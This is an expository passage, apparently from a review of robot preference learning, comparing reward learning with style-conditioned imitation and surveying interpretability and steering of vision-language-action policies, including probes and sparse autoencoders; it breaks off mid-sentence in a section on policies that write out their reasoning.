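*Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) looks for an alternative to an engineer's incomplete list of features. An algorithm can extract features from recordings of the robot, but these may have little to do with what people care about. Users can help by labelling which behaviours are similar, but this is tedious and doesn't immediately make the robot behave as they want.

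One solution is to use data that people produce anyway while browsing. In one study, 25 people designed signals for a small home robot, such as the sound and head movement it makes when it has found a lost item, by choosing from a database of thousands of options. They tried the options that interested them and ignored the rest. A model then learned features that were more similar for two options a person had tried, or two they had ignored, than for one of each. In a study with 42 other people, these features captured preferences more completely than features from the robot data alone, and needed fewer interactions to do so. But this only works for differences that appear in the database. For example, if every wiping motion in the database used the same force, browsing could not show how hard a user wants the robot to press.

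Another option is to replace the short list with a neural network that computes the reward from everything the robot senses, including force. The inputs are then less likely to leave out something important, but they also include many more irrelevant cues that the network could use.

### Wrong cues and exploited errors

Jeremy Tien and colleagues examined this problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023). Their learned rewards predicted preferences between unseen pairs of trajectories very well, yet policies trained on those rewards often performed badly. Irrelevant features, mistaken answers and missing information about the state made the problem worse. A learned reward can depend on something that merely accompanied the right behaviour in the data, like a cloned policy that brakes when the dashboard light comes on.

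The test pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, so the wrong cue predicts the user's preferences in both. Optimising the policy for predicted reward then takes the robot into states where the cue no longer matches what the user wants. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, the predicted rewards in those states were high but the true rewards were low.

A robot can exploit a small error in the shape of the reward even when none of the cues are wrong. Suppose Joel has weights (1, 2) but stops caring about extra clearance above 0.6, which corresponds to 30 cm. The weighted sum still increases with clearance beyond that point. It gives 2.1 to a trajectory with features (0.5, 0.8) and 2.2 to one with features (0.2, 1.0), so the robot chooses the second and takes a slow detour around the edge of the room. Joel's actual rewards are 1.7 for the first and 1.4 for the second, so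 he would have preferred the first.

One remedy is to show the user the trajectory with the highest predicted reward before relying on it, as the handover study did with a button in its interface. Joel would notice the detour at once. But his complaint alone wouldn't fully fix a weighted sum, because lowering the weight on clearance could bring the mug too close to the laptop on another route. The designers would have to add a feature that stops increasing at 30 cm.

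Limiting what the robot can choose also helps. In the handover study, it selected from 1,000 ready-made trajectories, so an error in the reward could not make it invent a strange new movement. Wang and colleagues' method similarly keeps the robot's actions close to those of a policy that can already do the job. With either limit, the robot may miss a better behaviour outside the permitted range.

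### Where the robot practises

Reinforcement learning is one way to find actions that score well on a learned reward. Gammelli and colleagues recommend it when trial and error requires few resources, as in a good simulator, and warn that exploring on a real robot can be costly or unsafe. Kim and colleagues note that a robot learning online may endanger its user in the early stages.

This problem is more serious for some preferences than for others. To keep a mug 30 cm from a laptop, the robot needs only a model of its own arm, a map of the table and a planner. Wiping an oiled surface gently but thoroughly involves friction, a soft cloth and whatever is stuck to the table, which are much harder to simulate. The robot could practise on Joel's table instead, but its failed attempts would leave the scratches he wants to avoid.

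Developers can do most of the robot's trial-and-error training in advance. Myers and colleagues trained policies in simulation for a range of possible preferences, so the user's answers only determined how to use them. They transferred a policy for pushing a cup to a real arm, where it worked in cases that had succeeded in simulation. A simulated expert answered the questions in that test. PREC avoids new trial and error by learning from movements that robots have already made.

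Preparing in advance limits Joel to the behaviours that the developers covered. If none of the recorded or simulated deliveries stays 30 cm from a laptop, a robot that has learned his weights perfectly may rate such a delivery highly and still be unable to produce it, whereas a planner with an accurate model of the room could.

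## Can imitation adapt as well if the preference is an input to the policy?

Imitation learning requires neither a simulator nor practice by trial and error, and it leaves no learned reward for the robot to exploit. A defender of imitation can also argue that most of its trouble with preferences arises because the policy never receives the preference of the person it is copying. If developers supply that preference as an input, one policy can serve everybody, and each user only has to set the input.

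### What the extra input changes

Call the input $z$. It can be a label such as "gentle", a whole sentence, or a *style code*, which is a short vector of numbers. Behaviour cloning then maximises

$$\sum_{(s,a,z)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s, z)$$

The best policy is still a mixture, but now only of the people whose recordings have the same $z$:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s, z) = \sum_u p(u \mid s, z)\, \pi_u(a \mid s)$$

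Here $u$ is what a demonstrator actually wanted. If $z$ reveals $u$ completely, only one term remains and the policy no longer blends preferences. In the earlier example, 70% of demonstrators press with 2 N and 30% with 8 N. A policy trained with squared error now presses with 2 N for "light" and 8 N for "hard", instead of 3.8 N for everybody.

Wrong labels cause some of the blending to return. If 10% of the recordings of each style are mislabelled, 21% of those labelled "hard" actually show light wiping, and the policy presses with 6.8 N when Marta asks for a hard wipe and 2.3 N when Joel asks for a light one. Marta's error is larger because her style is rarer, so mislabelled recordings make up a larger share of those labelled "hard".

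A fixed input also prevents the self-delusion described earlier.

A VLA can already take a preference as input, since it receives a sentence. But as the LIBERO-PeRM tests showed, this input only helps if the training data connects it to differences in behaviour, and most robot recordings have no preference labels.

### Learning the code from recordings

The missing input can come from an *encoder*, a second network $f$ that reads a whole recorded trajectory $\tau$ and outputs a code $z = f(\tau)$. Developers train the encoder and the policy together to predict the recorded actions.

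Suppose two recordings show the same table, cloth and arm position, but one person is about to press with 2 N and the other with 8 N. The state doesn't show which force comes next, so training can reduce the error only by encoding the force in $z$. If $z$ is a single number, it can't encode the whole trajectory, so it tends to encode whichever difference helps most in predicting the actions.

That difference may not be the preference. If the demonstrators varied more in how they handled the joystick than in how hard they wiped, the code may mostly describe joystick habits. Zhan, Tseng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Calibratable Policies using Programmatic Style-Consistency*, warn that codes learned without labels are not guaranteed to match the styles a user wants to control.

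Short programs can label the recordings instead. For example, a program can check whether a basketball player finished more than a set distance from where they started. During training, the policy is also penalized whenever the program's label for its trajectory differs from the one requested. One policy trained this way on tracking data from professional players could be set to 1,024 combinations of five styles, with four levels each. A similar program could label every wipe using a robot's force sensor, but this only works for preferences that somebody knows how to measure.

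### Asking for a style in words

Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026), in *TacStyle*, combine a learned code with a language model. Their encoder reduces each demonstration to one number, and training uses two losses. The first is the behaviour cloning loss with the code as an input:

$$\mathcal{L}_{bc} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s, f(\tau))\big]$$

The second controls the spacing of the codes:

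$$\mathcal{L}_{prop} = \mathbb{E}\big[(|z_i - z_j| - \beta\, d(\tau_i, \tau_j))^2\big]$$

Here $d$ is the average distance between the states of two trajectories at matching times, and $\beta$ is a scale that training also adjusts. If the gentlest wipe has code 0, the firmest has code 1, and a third wipe's behaviour is a quarter of the way from the gentlest to the firmest, this loss pulls the third code towards 0.25. Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{bc} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{prop}$, where $\lambda$ weights the spacing loss.

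When the robot is in use, the language model GPT-4o mini chooses the code. Its prompt contains the range of codes, a description of the style at each end of the range, the current code and the user's request. Developers therefore need to label only the two extreme styles.

The researchers tested this on two tasks. A simulated arm wiped a table, with 30 demonstrations at five arm heights, where a lower arm pressed harder. A real arm helped a person fold a T-shirt, with 15 demonstrations at three levels of tightness. The test requests covered seven wiping styles and five folding styles, including some between the demonstrated ones.

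TacStyle had the lowest average error on both tasks. A policy that took the verbal description as input did almost as well when every training style had labels. When it had labels only for the two extremes, as TacStyle did, it performed worst of all. Leaving out the spacing loss made little difference to wiping but made folding much less accurate.

Robledo and colleagues also tried relative requests. Starting from the tightest fold, they asked the robot five times to fold "a bit more loosely than before". TacStyle loosened the fold a little each time. When they started from the loosest fold and made the opposite request, it tightened the fold step by step. The language-conditioned policy soon settled on about the same tightness in both directions, and describing the previous fold in the prompt didn't help. The policy's language encoder gave the two opposite requests similar representations,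 so the policy received almost the same input for both.

This result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers told GPT-4o mini in its prompt that the styles vary linearly and gave it rules for relative requests. The model should move the code by about 10–20% of the range for "slightly more" and about 30–40% for "much more". Five "slightly more" requests would therefore cover between half and all of the range. The evenly spaced code does make such rules possible.

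A bigger limitation is that no users took part. A second copy of GPT-4o mini, with extra information about the tasks, wrote both the training labels and the test requests. One of its phrases, "wipe the cloth firmly with low height", mentions a detail of the robot's motion that Joel would have no reason to think about. The error measure compares arm positions, not forces, so it doesn't show whether the same code would produce the same pressure on a higher table. The code is also only one number, so it can't handle a request such as "firmly but slowly" if firmness and speed vary independently.

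### Choosing a style on a map

*PECAN* (Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey, 2024) tested a learned style code with real users. Its interface shows the codes as a slider or a square, and the user clicks a point to see how the robot would behave.

PECAN uses one encoder for the task and another for the style. People label only the extreme demonstrations, giving the same label to similar styles in different tasks. The network learns to reconstruct the demonstrations while placing each labelled extreme in its own corner of the style map. In practice, the intermediate styles end up in order between these extremes. The network outputs a whole trajectory from the task and the style, with no camera input, so it is simpler than the policies discussed so far.

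In a study with 14 people, the slider controlled how far a robot arm stayed from the user's body. Participants learned to use it while the robot handed over a plate and placed a cup, then used it without a preview when the robot poured coffee. They needed significantly fewer attempts with PECAN than with an earlier method whose slider could mean different things in different tasks. But each participant had already demonstrated the two extremes for pouring, so the study doesn't show that a style carries over to a task nobody has recorded.

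The researchers then compared PECAN with APReL, which learns a reward from comparisons. Participants had to make a simulated car match a target speed and following distance, to within 15 km/h and 5 feet. APReL had an advantage because its reward features were the car's true speed and distance, while PECAN had to learn its map from 24 demonstrations.

Ten people used both systems without practice. Another ten practised with each system for ten minutes first. An attempt in the table is one click on the map or one answer to a comparison.

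| Measure | PECAN, no practice | APReL, no practice | PECAN, after practice | APReL, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per target | 6.1 | 7.2 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Preference rating out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The differences without practice were not statistically significant. After practice, people needed significantly fewer attempts with PECAN and came closer to the target. They also rated PECAN much higher, and nine of the ten preferred it. Some APReL users complained that both options changed speed and distance together when they wanted to raise one and lower the other.

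Nemlekar and colleagues didn't compare total time. PECAN shows the chosen style immediately, while APReL has to generate each question and update its estimate after each answer, so comparing total time would probably have favoured PECAN further.

The task may also have suited PECAN, because participants knew the target and could work out which way to move on the map. Comparisons might be easier for a user who recognises the right pressure only when they feel it, and some participants said they liked watching two trajectories and choosing one.

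The study also changed both the interface and the learning method. A reward-based robot could offer a similar map, with one axis for the weight on speed and the other for the weight on clearance. The results are therefore good evidence for letting practised users choose a style directly, but they don't show that imitation works better than learning a reward.

### Richer prompts for a large model

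*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea in a VLA with about five billion parameters. Besides the task, its training prompts can include the current step, the length of the recording, a quality score from 1 to 5, a label for mistakes and images of how the scene should soon look. Training randomly leaves out parts of the prompt so that the model can also work without them.

These labels allow the model to learn from recordings that developers would often discard, including failures. To test this, the researchers ranked their laundry-folding demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and all of them, with and without the labels. Adding worse demonstrations could reduce performance without the labels, but with them performance kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average quality fell. We would expect this from the mixture argument,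 because a policy that receives the quality as an input doesn't have to blend good folds with bad ones.

π0.7 was also better than earlier models at following instructions that contradicted its training data. For example, it could put rubbish in the dish bin and dishes in the rubbish, although the recordings showed the opposite. Moving food from the microwave to the fridge, which reversed another recorded task, worked well only when the prompt included generated images of the next goal.

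None of these experiments tested individual preferences. The researchers always asked for top quality, no mistakes and a speed near the fast end of the recordings. They did not test whether asking for the length of a slow recording would make the robot carry Joel's mug carefully. A recording may be long because of clumsiness rather than care, although the quality and mistake labels may help to separate the two. The prompt has no dedicated label for clearance or pressure. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a beta service that lets outside developers fine-tune its latest models, so they could try adding descriptions of clearance and pressure to their own data.

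### Changing a policy after training

Many existing policies have no style input and choose between styles by chance. *Behavior Uncloning* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents MoRE, a method that edits such a policy so that it mostly uses the desired styles, which the paper calls modes. In one example, a robot has learned to hand over a knife both handle first and blade first.

MoRE first trains a classifier to recognise the mode from the policy's internal activations or predicted actions. It then adjusts the policy on examples of an unwanted mode so that the classifier assigns them to a wanted one. It does this only at moments when the classifier gives the unwanted mode a probability below 50%, because later changes are more likely to spoil the movement than to redirect it. Ordinary imitation of the wanted examples preserves the skill. Editing takes fewer than 500 training steps, and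 the finished policy doesn't need the classifier.

The table shows the percentage of simulated attempts in which the robot both finished the task and used the requested mode. CPL is an earlier method that trains a policy directly on preferred and rejected behaviour without a separate reward. The last column shows results for policies trained from scratch only on demonstrations of the requested mode.

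| Task | Original policy | CPL | MoRE | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, two modes | 50.0 | 90.3 | 98.3 | 100.0 |
| Push-Wall, two modes | 37.0 | 50.7 | 80.7 | 78.0 |
| Push-Pillars, four modes | 21.5 | 49.5 | 72.3 | 72.5 |
| Walking robot, two modes | 50.0 | 67.7 | 84.3 | 100.0 |

On average, MoRE raised the rate from 40% to 84%. On Push-T and the walking task, the original policy always finished but used the requested mode half the time, as expected from the mixture argument when two modes are equally common.

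MoRE needs examples with mode labels, though these can come from the policy's own attempts. On Push-T, editing with such attempts raised the rate from 48% to 88%. MoRE selects among modes the policy has already learned and stores the choice in the policy's weights, so Marta and Joel would need separate copies of the policy. A policy with a style input could switch between their preferences.

### Comparing copying and rewards on 50 drivers

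A fair comparison of imitation with reward learning should use the same people and the same recordings. *Driving Like Yourself* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison on Person2Drive, a dataset of 50 people driving four one-kilometre routes in a simulator. Each person drove two routes eight times and the other two twice.

To measure style, the researchers describe driving with the ten indicators that vary most between drivers. They then calculate how far the car's distribution of indicators is from the driver's, using a distance called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and convert it to a similarity score:

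$$\text{similarity} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{MMD}}$$

Behaviour cloning scored 0.681, preference learning 0.680 and inverse reinforcement learning 0.659, where 1 means the distributions are identical. The researchers' own method scored 0.706. It trains a model to estimate the style indicators from a trajectory, then adjusts the last part of a driving network until its planned trajectories have indicators like the driver's.

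Copying appeared to do at least as well as the reward-based methods, but Dong and colleagues describe this comparison in only two sentences. They don't say which routes it covered, what features the inverse reinforcement learning used, where the preference comparisons came from or how much the scores varied between training runs.

Their method also averages 0.680 in the paper's main results, not 0.706, and they don't explain the difference. That difference of about 0.026 is larger than the 0.022 between behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning, so the scores can't support a ranking of the methods. If 0.680 is the right figure, their method and behaviour cloning are level.

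None of the methods came close to reproducing a particular driver. Drives by the same person had an average similarity of 0.941, compared with 0.681 for drives by different people. If these figures are comparable with the scores for the cars, the behaviour-cloned car resembled its own driver no more than another person did. Even a score of 0.706 is only about a tenth of the way from 0.681 to 0.941.

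A car that drives like its driver also won't necessarily satisfy them. The students in Basu and colleagues' study preferred, on average, a more defensive style than their own. Dong and colleagues asked 50 people which car they preferred, and 76% on one route and 72% on the other chose the personalised car over one with no personalisation. But the survey didn't include behaviour cloning, the reward-based methods or a car that drove more cautiously than the participant.

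### When judging is easier than doing

It isn't obvious that learning a reward first should ever help. Suppose Joel has compared some pairs of trajectories. The robot can use his answers to train a policy directly, by making the trajectories he preferred more probable. Or it can fit a reward to his answers and then train a policy to score well on it. The reward comes from the same answers, so it can't contain more information about Joel.

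Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that the two routes lead to the same policy under ideal conditions. Any policy can also serve as a reward function, by scoring a trajectory according to the log-probability that the policy gives it:

$$r_\pi(\tau) = \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The two-stage method trains a policy to make its trajectory probabilities proportional to $e^{r(\tau)}$. When the world responds predictably, $e^{r_\pi(\tau)}$ is the probability that $\pi$ gives to $\tau$, so the second stage returns the original policy. The proof assumes that the reward model and the policy can represent the same functions and that training finds the best solution.

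In practice, the two-stage method worked better when both methods were used to train language models to write summaries, with the same human comparisons, starting model and optimiser. When another language model judged the summaries, the two-stage models won about 10 to 12 percentage points more often, and this advantage stayed roughly constant across different amounts of data.

Swamy and colleagues think this happens because judging a result is often simpler than producing a good one. In their example of a maze, you can judge a route by checking that it reaches the exit without passing through a wall, but a policy needs the right direction for every square. If the rule for judging is simpler, it takes fewer examples to learn, and the second stage then only has to consider policies that suit a simple rule.

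This explanation predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as doing. To test this, the researchers first limited the summaries to two words, which leaves almost no sequence of choices to plan. The advantage fell to about one point. They then scored full summaries by how closely the wording matched a reference text. A model can judge a summary this way only if it can produce the reference itself, so judging is no easier than writing. The advantage disappeared in this test. The second test also avoids a possible objection to the first, that very short summaries leave little room for any method to improve.

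Clearance is a good candidate for learning a reward first. "Stay 30 cm from the laptop" is a short rule, but following it requires different arm movements for every arrangement of the table. Learning a reward first may help less with pressure. If the robot has a controller that can hold a set force, "press with 2 N" describes both the preference and almost everything the robot has to do.

These results may not fully carry over to robots. When a language model adds a word, the resulting text is known exactly, but a robot can't predict exactly how a cloth will slide across an oiled table. The second stage is therefore harder for a robot and can introduce errors that the summary experiments didn't have.

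The same explanation also partly supports style codes. Learning a reward helps by narrowing the set of policies that training has to search, and so does giving the policy a style input. Developers have already trained that policy to do the task in many styles, so Joel's feedback is needed only to choose the right $z$. A learned reward may therefore add little if the code covers what he wants, and should help most when it doesn't.

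### What the style input cannot supply

Suppose all the demonstrators kept the mug between 10 and 25 cm from the laptop. If Joel moves a clearance slider to its limit, he gets about 25 cm, not the 30 cm he wants. Training doesn't determine what a code beyond that limit should do, and TacStyle's language model can only choose codes within the learned range. To add a new style to PECAN's map, someone has to demonstrate and label its extremes. A map with $d$ separate styles ideally needs $2^d$ labelled corners, so pressure, speed and clearance would need eight. A robot that plans from a reward doesn't need any of these recordings.

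Large policies can sometimes generalize beyond their demonstrations. π0.7 folded shirts with a type of robot arm for which it had no laundry-folding data. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 81% for ten experienced operators who were also folding a shirt with that robot for the first time. It grasped the cloth from directly above, although the operators in the training data had often tilted the gripper. The new grasp helped the robot finish the task, but Ai and colleagues didn't test whether a user could ask for a gentler or more cautious style than anyone had demonstrated.

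New trade-offs are harder still. Suppose somebody puts a vase 50 cm from the laptop, and the mug has to pass between them. Joel would like 30 cm of clearance from each, which is impossible. If he minds a shortfall near the laptop twice as much, a reward-based robot could choose the distance $x$ from the laptop that minimises

$$2(30 - x)^2 + (x - 20)^2$$

The answer is about 27 cm from the laptop and 23 cm from the vase. A style code that means "30 cm from the laptop" doesn't specify a distance from the vase, so the policy's path would depend on what happens to be in similar recordings. However, the reward-based robot needs more information. Its features have to include the distance from the vase, and Joel has to reveal how much he cares about that distance.

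A program could change the imitation policy's style code during the task, for example to make the robot move slowly near the laptop and quickly everywhere else. That would make better use of the existing recordings, but the program would still need a value for how much clearance Joel would give up for a faster delivery. He would have to state that himself, or the robot would have to estimate it from his feedback, as reward-based methods do.

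## Why is it hard to say what an imitation-trained policy has learned?

A style code can make a policy carry the mug well clear of the laptop, but it doesn't show what the policy is responding to. Joel would want to know that before he rearranges his table. Behaviour cloning gives him no record of it, because its loss measures only how closely the policy matches the recorded actions and has no term for the reasons behind them.

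### Different rules with the same score

Suppose the mug's path comes down to one number, $y$, its distance from the left edge of the table as it passes the laptop. The laptop's right-hand side is at $L$ on the same scale. In every recording, $L$ is 40 cm and the mug passes at 70 cm. One network might have learned to stay 30 cm from the laptop, and another to pass the 70 cm mark:

$$y = L + 30 \qquad \text{or} \qquad y = 70$$

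Both rules reproduce every demonstration, so they get the same score, as does any rule $y = aL + b$ with $40a + b = 70$. Their results differ only when the laptop moves. If somebody pushes it 20 cm to the right, the mug passes at $70 + 20a$ cm, which leaves a clearance of $10 + 20a$ cm. Joel gets his 30 cm if $a = 1$, only 10 cm if $a = 0$, and something in between if the network learned a blend of the two.

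If the recordings showed the laptop in many places, a fixed path would no longer fit them. But they still wouldn't force the network to store "30 cm from the laptop", because the loss is the same for any internal arrangement that gives the same commands.

### What researchers can see inside a network

Joel can move objects and watch the robot, but he can't try every arrangement. Researchers hope to learn more from a network's *activations*, the numbers that its layers compute between the camera image and the arm command.

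A *saliency map* colours each pixel of an image by how much a small change there would alter the policy's output. If a laptop is highlighted, the robot's command is sensitive to that part of the image. But the map would look much the same whether the policy protects electronics or avoids dark objects, and it covers only small changes to one image.

Hiding part of the scene is a stronger test. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, masked part of the workspace for ACT, a fairly small policy that takes no instructions. Its success rate fell from 100% to 10% on one two-armed task and from 78% to 20% on another. The policy clearly relied on something in that region, but the mask removes an object's identity, colour and position at once, so the result can't show which of them mattered.

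A *probe* is a small model that tries to read a chosen quantity from the activations $x$, usually with a linear formula:

$$\hat{\xi} = W^\top x + b$$

Here $\hat{\xi}$ is the estimate (of the gripper's height, for example), and researchers fit $W$ and $b$ to labelled examples. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, probed four VLAs this way. On held-out data, the probes accounted for 81 to 100% of the variation in the gripper's position, but they predicted the robot's next movements much less well.

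A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the policy may not act on it. Grant and colleagues found that probes could identify the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy in every VLA they tested. Yet when they told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 97% of 30 attempts. A probe could probably also read the laptop's position from a network that always passes the 70 cm mark, since the laptop is in the picture. Probes find only what somebody chose to label, and *Beyond Task Success* (2026) points out that they provide no common set of features for comparing models.

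#### Splitting activations into features

*Sparse autoencoders* look for internal features without labels. An *internal feature* is a pattern of activations that corresponds to something a person can name. Researchers can't simply read off one neuron at a time, because a neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder instead rebuilds each set of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a learned dictionary:

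$$x \approx \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, and $z_i$ is how strongly that feature is active at the moment. In one autoencoder for π0.5, $x$ has 2,048 numbers and the dictionary has 2,048 features. An encoder scores every feature, keeps the 100 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary until the sum comes close to the original activations. Because so few features can be active at once, each one tends to stand for something that recurs. A person then looks at the moments when a feature is strongest and tries to name it.

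A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a policy's activations closely and still lose information the policy needs. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced the activations of OpenVLA, an open-source model, with the autoencoder's reconstructions. At one layer the reconstruction captured 99.8% of the variation, but task success fell from 68% to 0.2%. With π0.5, however, the success rate stayed at or above 95% at every layer they tried.

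Researchers test whether a feature affects the robot's behavior by changing it while the robot works. They might add a multiple of $d_i$ to the activations, or set $z_i$ to zero, and watch the arm. Like hiding part of the scene, this tests cause and effect, but inside the network. It can't confirm that the feature's label is correct. If removing a feature makes the arm fail at everything, "grasping", "timing" and "holding still" all remain plausible labels.

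### General concepts or memorised episodes?

In March 2026, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues tested whether VLAs had learned concepts or memorised their recordings (*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*). They called a feature general if it responded to the same kind of event, such as a grasp, across many episodes, and memorised if it stayed active through most of one episode or one familiar scene. They labelled 30 features by hand, then trained a classifier to sort the rest based on how many episodes each feature appeared in, how often it switched on, how strongly and for how long.

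| Model and fine-tuning data | Features classed as memorised |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA, one part of LIBERO | 99.6% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID (real-robot recordings of 1,545 tasks) | 89.2% |

Although general features are few, the four that Swann and colleagues describe for LIBERO each appear in more than 99% of episodes, so these percentages don't mean that the robots replay recordings 90% of the time. One becomes active as the gripper lines up above an object, and another while the arm carries the object to its goal. When the researchers strengthened the first in simulation, the arm hovered over the object without picking it up. Strengthening the second made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the goal.

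The classifier may also label some real concepts as memories. In the DROID version, the odds of a feature counting as general are about ten times as high if it appears in 99% of episodes as if it appears in 2%, all else being equal. A feature for "keep liquids away from electronics" would be rare in most datasets, because few recordings contain both a drink and a laptop. Swann and colleagues advise comparing the percentages instead of taking each at face value. The comparison between LIBERO and DROID is still imprecise because their classifiers were fitted separately, but it fits the earlier evidence that varied recordings reduce shortcuts.

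Across more than 420,000 robot runs, Grant and colleagues recorded a policy's activations during one task, then wrote them into the same policy while it was given a different scene and instruction. They reasoned that the arm should find the cup in the new scene if the activations meant "pick up the cup", but repeat the old movement if they encoded a path. With π0.5 in simulation, the movements matched the old task more closely than the new one 99.6% of the time. The figure was 52% for SmolVLA and 57% for GR00T N1.5.

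They repeated the experiment on a real arm with two tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. The transplanted activations made the arm do the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. They then moved the recorded object 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 trials, the arm went to where the object used to be, even when nothing was there.

This result is not strong evidence of memorised coordinates, because the transplant went into the last two of the 18 layers in π0.5's *action expert*, the part that generates movements. By that stage, even a policy that locates every object correctly must have computed where to send the arm, so copying those activations would copy the old destination too. Without the transplant, the same policy went to the object's new position. The experiment therefore shows that the late layers encode a location rather than the concept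 of a cup, but it doesn't show how the policy determined that location.

A policy's ordinary behaviour is better evidence of memorisation. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which OpenVLA and π0 failed every task when LIBERO's objects were moved slightly, and π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time.

### Can changing a feature change the robot's style?

If a policy does contain a feature for speed or clearance, Joel might be able to adjust it directly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) describes an early attempt. Each layer of a VLA includes a step that adds up thousands of fixed vectors, weighted according to the input. Because these models began as language models, researchers can check which words each vector makes more likely. The team collected vectors linked to words such as "slow" or "fast" and held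 their weights at a fixed value while the robot worked. In simulation, the "fast" group made OpenVLA's arm move 28% further on average than the "slow" group.

They then fine-tuned π0-FAST, a relative of π0, to control a real arm. The training data included 75 recordings of the arm lifting a toy penguin to different heights and 120 of it moving a toy seal at different speeds, with no labels for height or speed. Over ten runs each, the "low" vectors produced the lowest paths, but the "high" ones made little difference. In the speed test, the "slow" vectors had an effect, but the "fast" ones had hardly any.

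However, the arm followed the unsteered policy throughout, while the researchers only calculated what the steered policy would have commanded at each step. The result suggests that the network links the word "slow" to smaller movements, which is a fairly general concept. It doesn't show that a robot steered this way would finish the job slowly or carry a full mug without spilling.

Buurmeijer and colleagues got clearer results on a real robot by steering with a probe. When the probe's estimate falls below the wanted range, their method adds the smallest change that brings it up to the minimum, $\xi_{\min}$:

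$$u = (\xi_{\min} - \hat{\xi})\, \frac{W}{\|W\|^2}$$

Putting $x + u$ into the probe's formula gives exactly $\xi_{\min}$, but this doesn't show that the arm will behave as preferred. The researchers therefore ran π0.5 and counted how often it did. They ran the bottle test in simulation and the others on a real arm.

| Preferred behaviour | Unsteered | Preference in the prompt | Häon and colleagues' method | Probe steering |
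|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Hold a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not plastic, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The mug result is a change of style because the robot picked up the mug either way. It also shows that a policy can contain a usable distinction that the prompt only partly brings out. But the probes needed labelled runs that included both outcomes, 50 runs for each real task. If Joel's robot never passes the laptop at 30 cm, there are no examples of that behavior to fit the probe to. The researchers also steered the same tasks they had collected the runs from, so the mug result doesn't show that the network has a concept of handles that would carry over to a saucepan.

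#### Features tied to events

Jin and colleagues developed a way to choose features by what the robot does, without naming each by hand. Their method finds the main turning points in the arm's path, groups similar ones and scores each feature by how sharply it changes at those points. In OpenVLA, switching off the top five features one at a time lowered average success from 68% to 49%, while switching off random ones had no such effect. The top features mattered about as much in other tasks as in the one where the researchers found them, which suggests that they reflect shared patterns of movement rather than single memorised episodes.

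π0.5 was harder to interpret. Switching off single features in its vision-language part changed almost nothing, and switching off the top-ranked features in most layers of its action expert brought success close to zero.

Turning features up worked better. In each of two simulated tasks, multiplying one feature by 1.5 made the arm lift a bowl 6 or 7 cm higher, and the arm still succeeded every time. But one of the two features came from the random comparison group, so the scoring method hadn't predicted its effect. On a real robot, changing features altered how close the arm came to the coloured chips it was meant to approach. Jin and colleagues limited the strength of these changes because they feared sudden large movements, and they describe how to choose a feature and strength that will produce a desired change as an open problem.

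#### Features with more than one number

A position in space takes three numbers to describe, but a sparse autoencoder gives each feature only one, so it may split the gripper's position into many features, each covering a small region. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (October 2026) replaces each number with a small block, usually of three, that switches on or off as a unit. The size of the block's values shows how strongly the feature is present, and their pattern shows which variant of the feature is present.

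Some of the resulting features look like general concepts. One in π0.5 responds to containers in both camera images and the words of an instruction, with different containers in different parts of the block. The researchers didn't estimate what share of the features were memorised.

They also used the blocks to redirect a robot. The instruction named one object, and changing about two features made the robot go for another. Over 60 trials with objects in random positions, the robot chose the other object every time and put it in the basket in 93% of trials. With ordinary sparse autoencoders trained on the same data, the figures were 88% and 75%. This is precise control over which object the robot takes, but the tests didn't cover speed, force or clearance.

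Another experiment is closer to what Joel needs because it linked a feature to training data, which people can change. One feature in π0.5 became active when the robot recovered from a missed grasp. The researchers found the moments in the training recordings where it was active, about 1.4% of the data, and fine-tuned a new policy that did not learn from the actions in those moments. When they closed the gripper by hand before a grasp, the ordinary policy took 3.1 seconds to reopen it and the new one took 12.9. (These figures come from the paper's table, which covers 15 trials, while its text gives 1.9 and 14.3 seconds for five trials.) The new policy still completed all 20 ordinary pick-and-place trials. If a similar feature existed for passing close to a laptop, engineers could find the recordings the policy learned the habit from and leave them out of training.

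### Policies that write out their reasoning

Some VLAs output a written plan or explanation before they act, which Joel could read without decoding activations. But a sentence like "The laptop is on the left, so I will go around it" helps him only if the robot would have taken a different route without the laptop.

In training, the text and the actions are largely separate exercises. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, fine-tuned π0 to write plans by minimising

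$$\lambda_{\text{reason}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{reason}} + \lambda_{\text{act}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}$$

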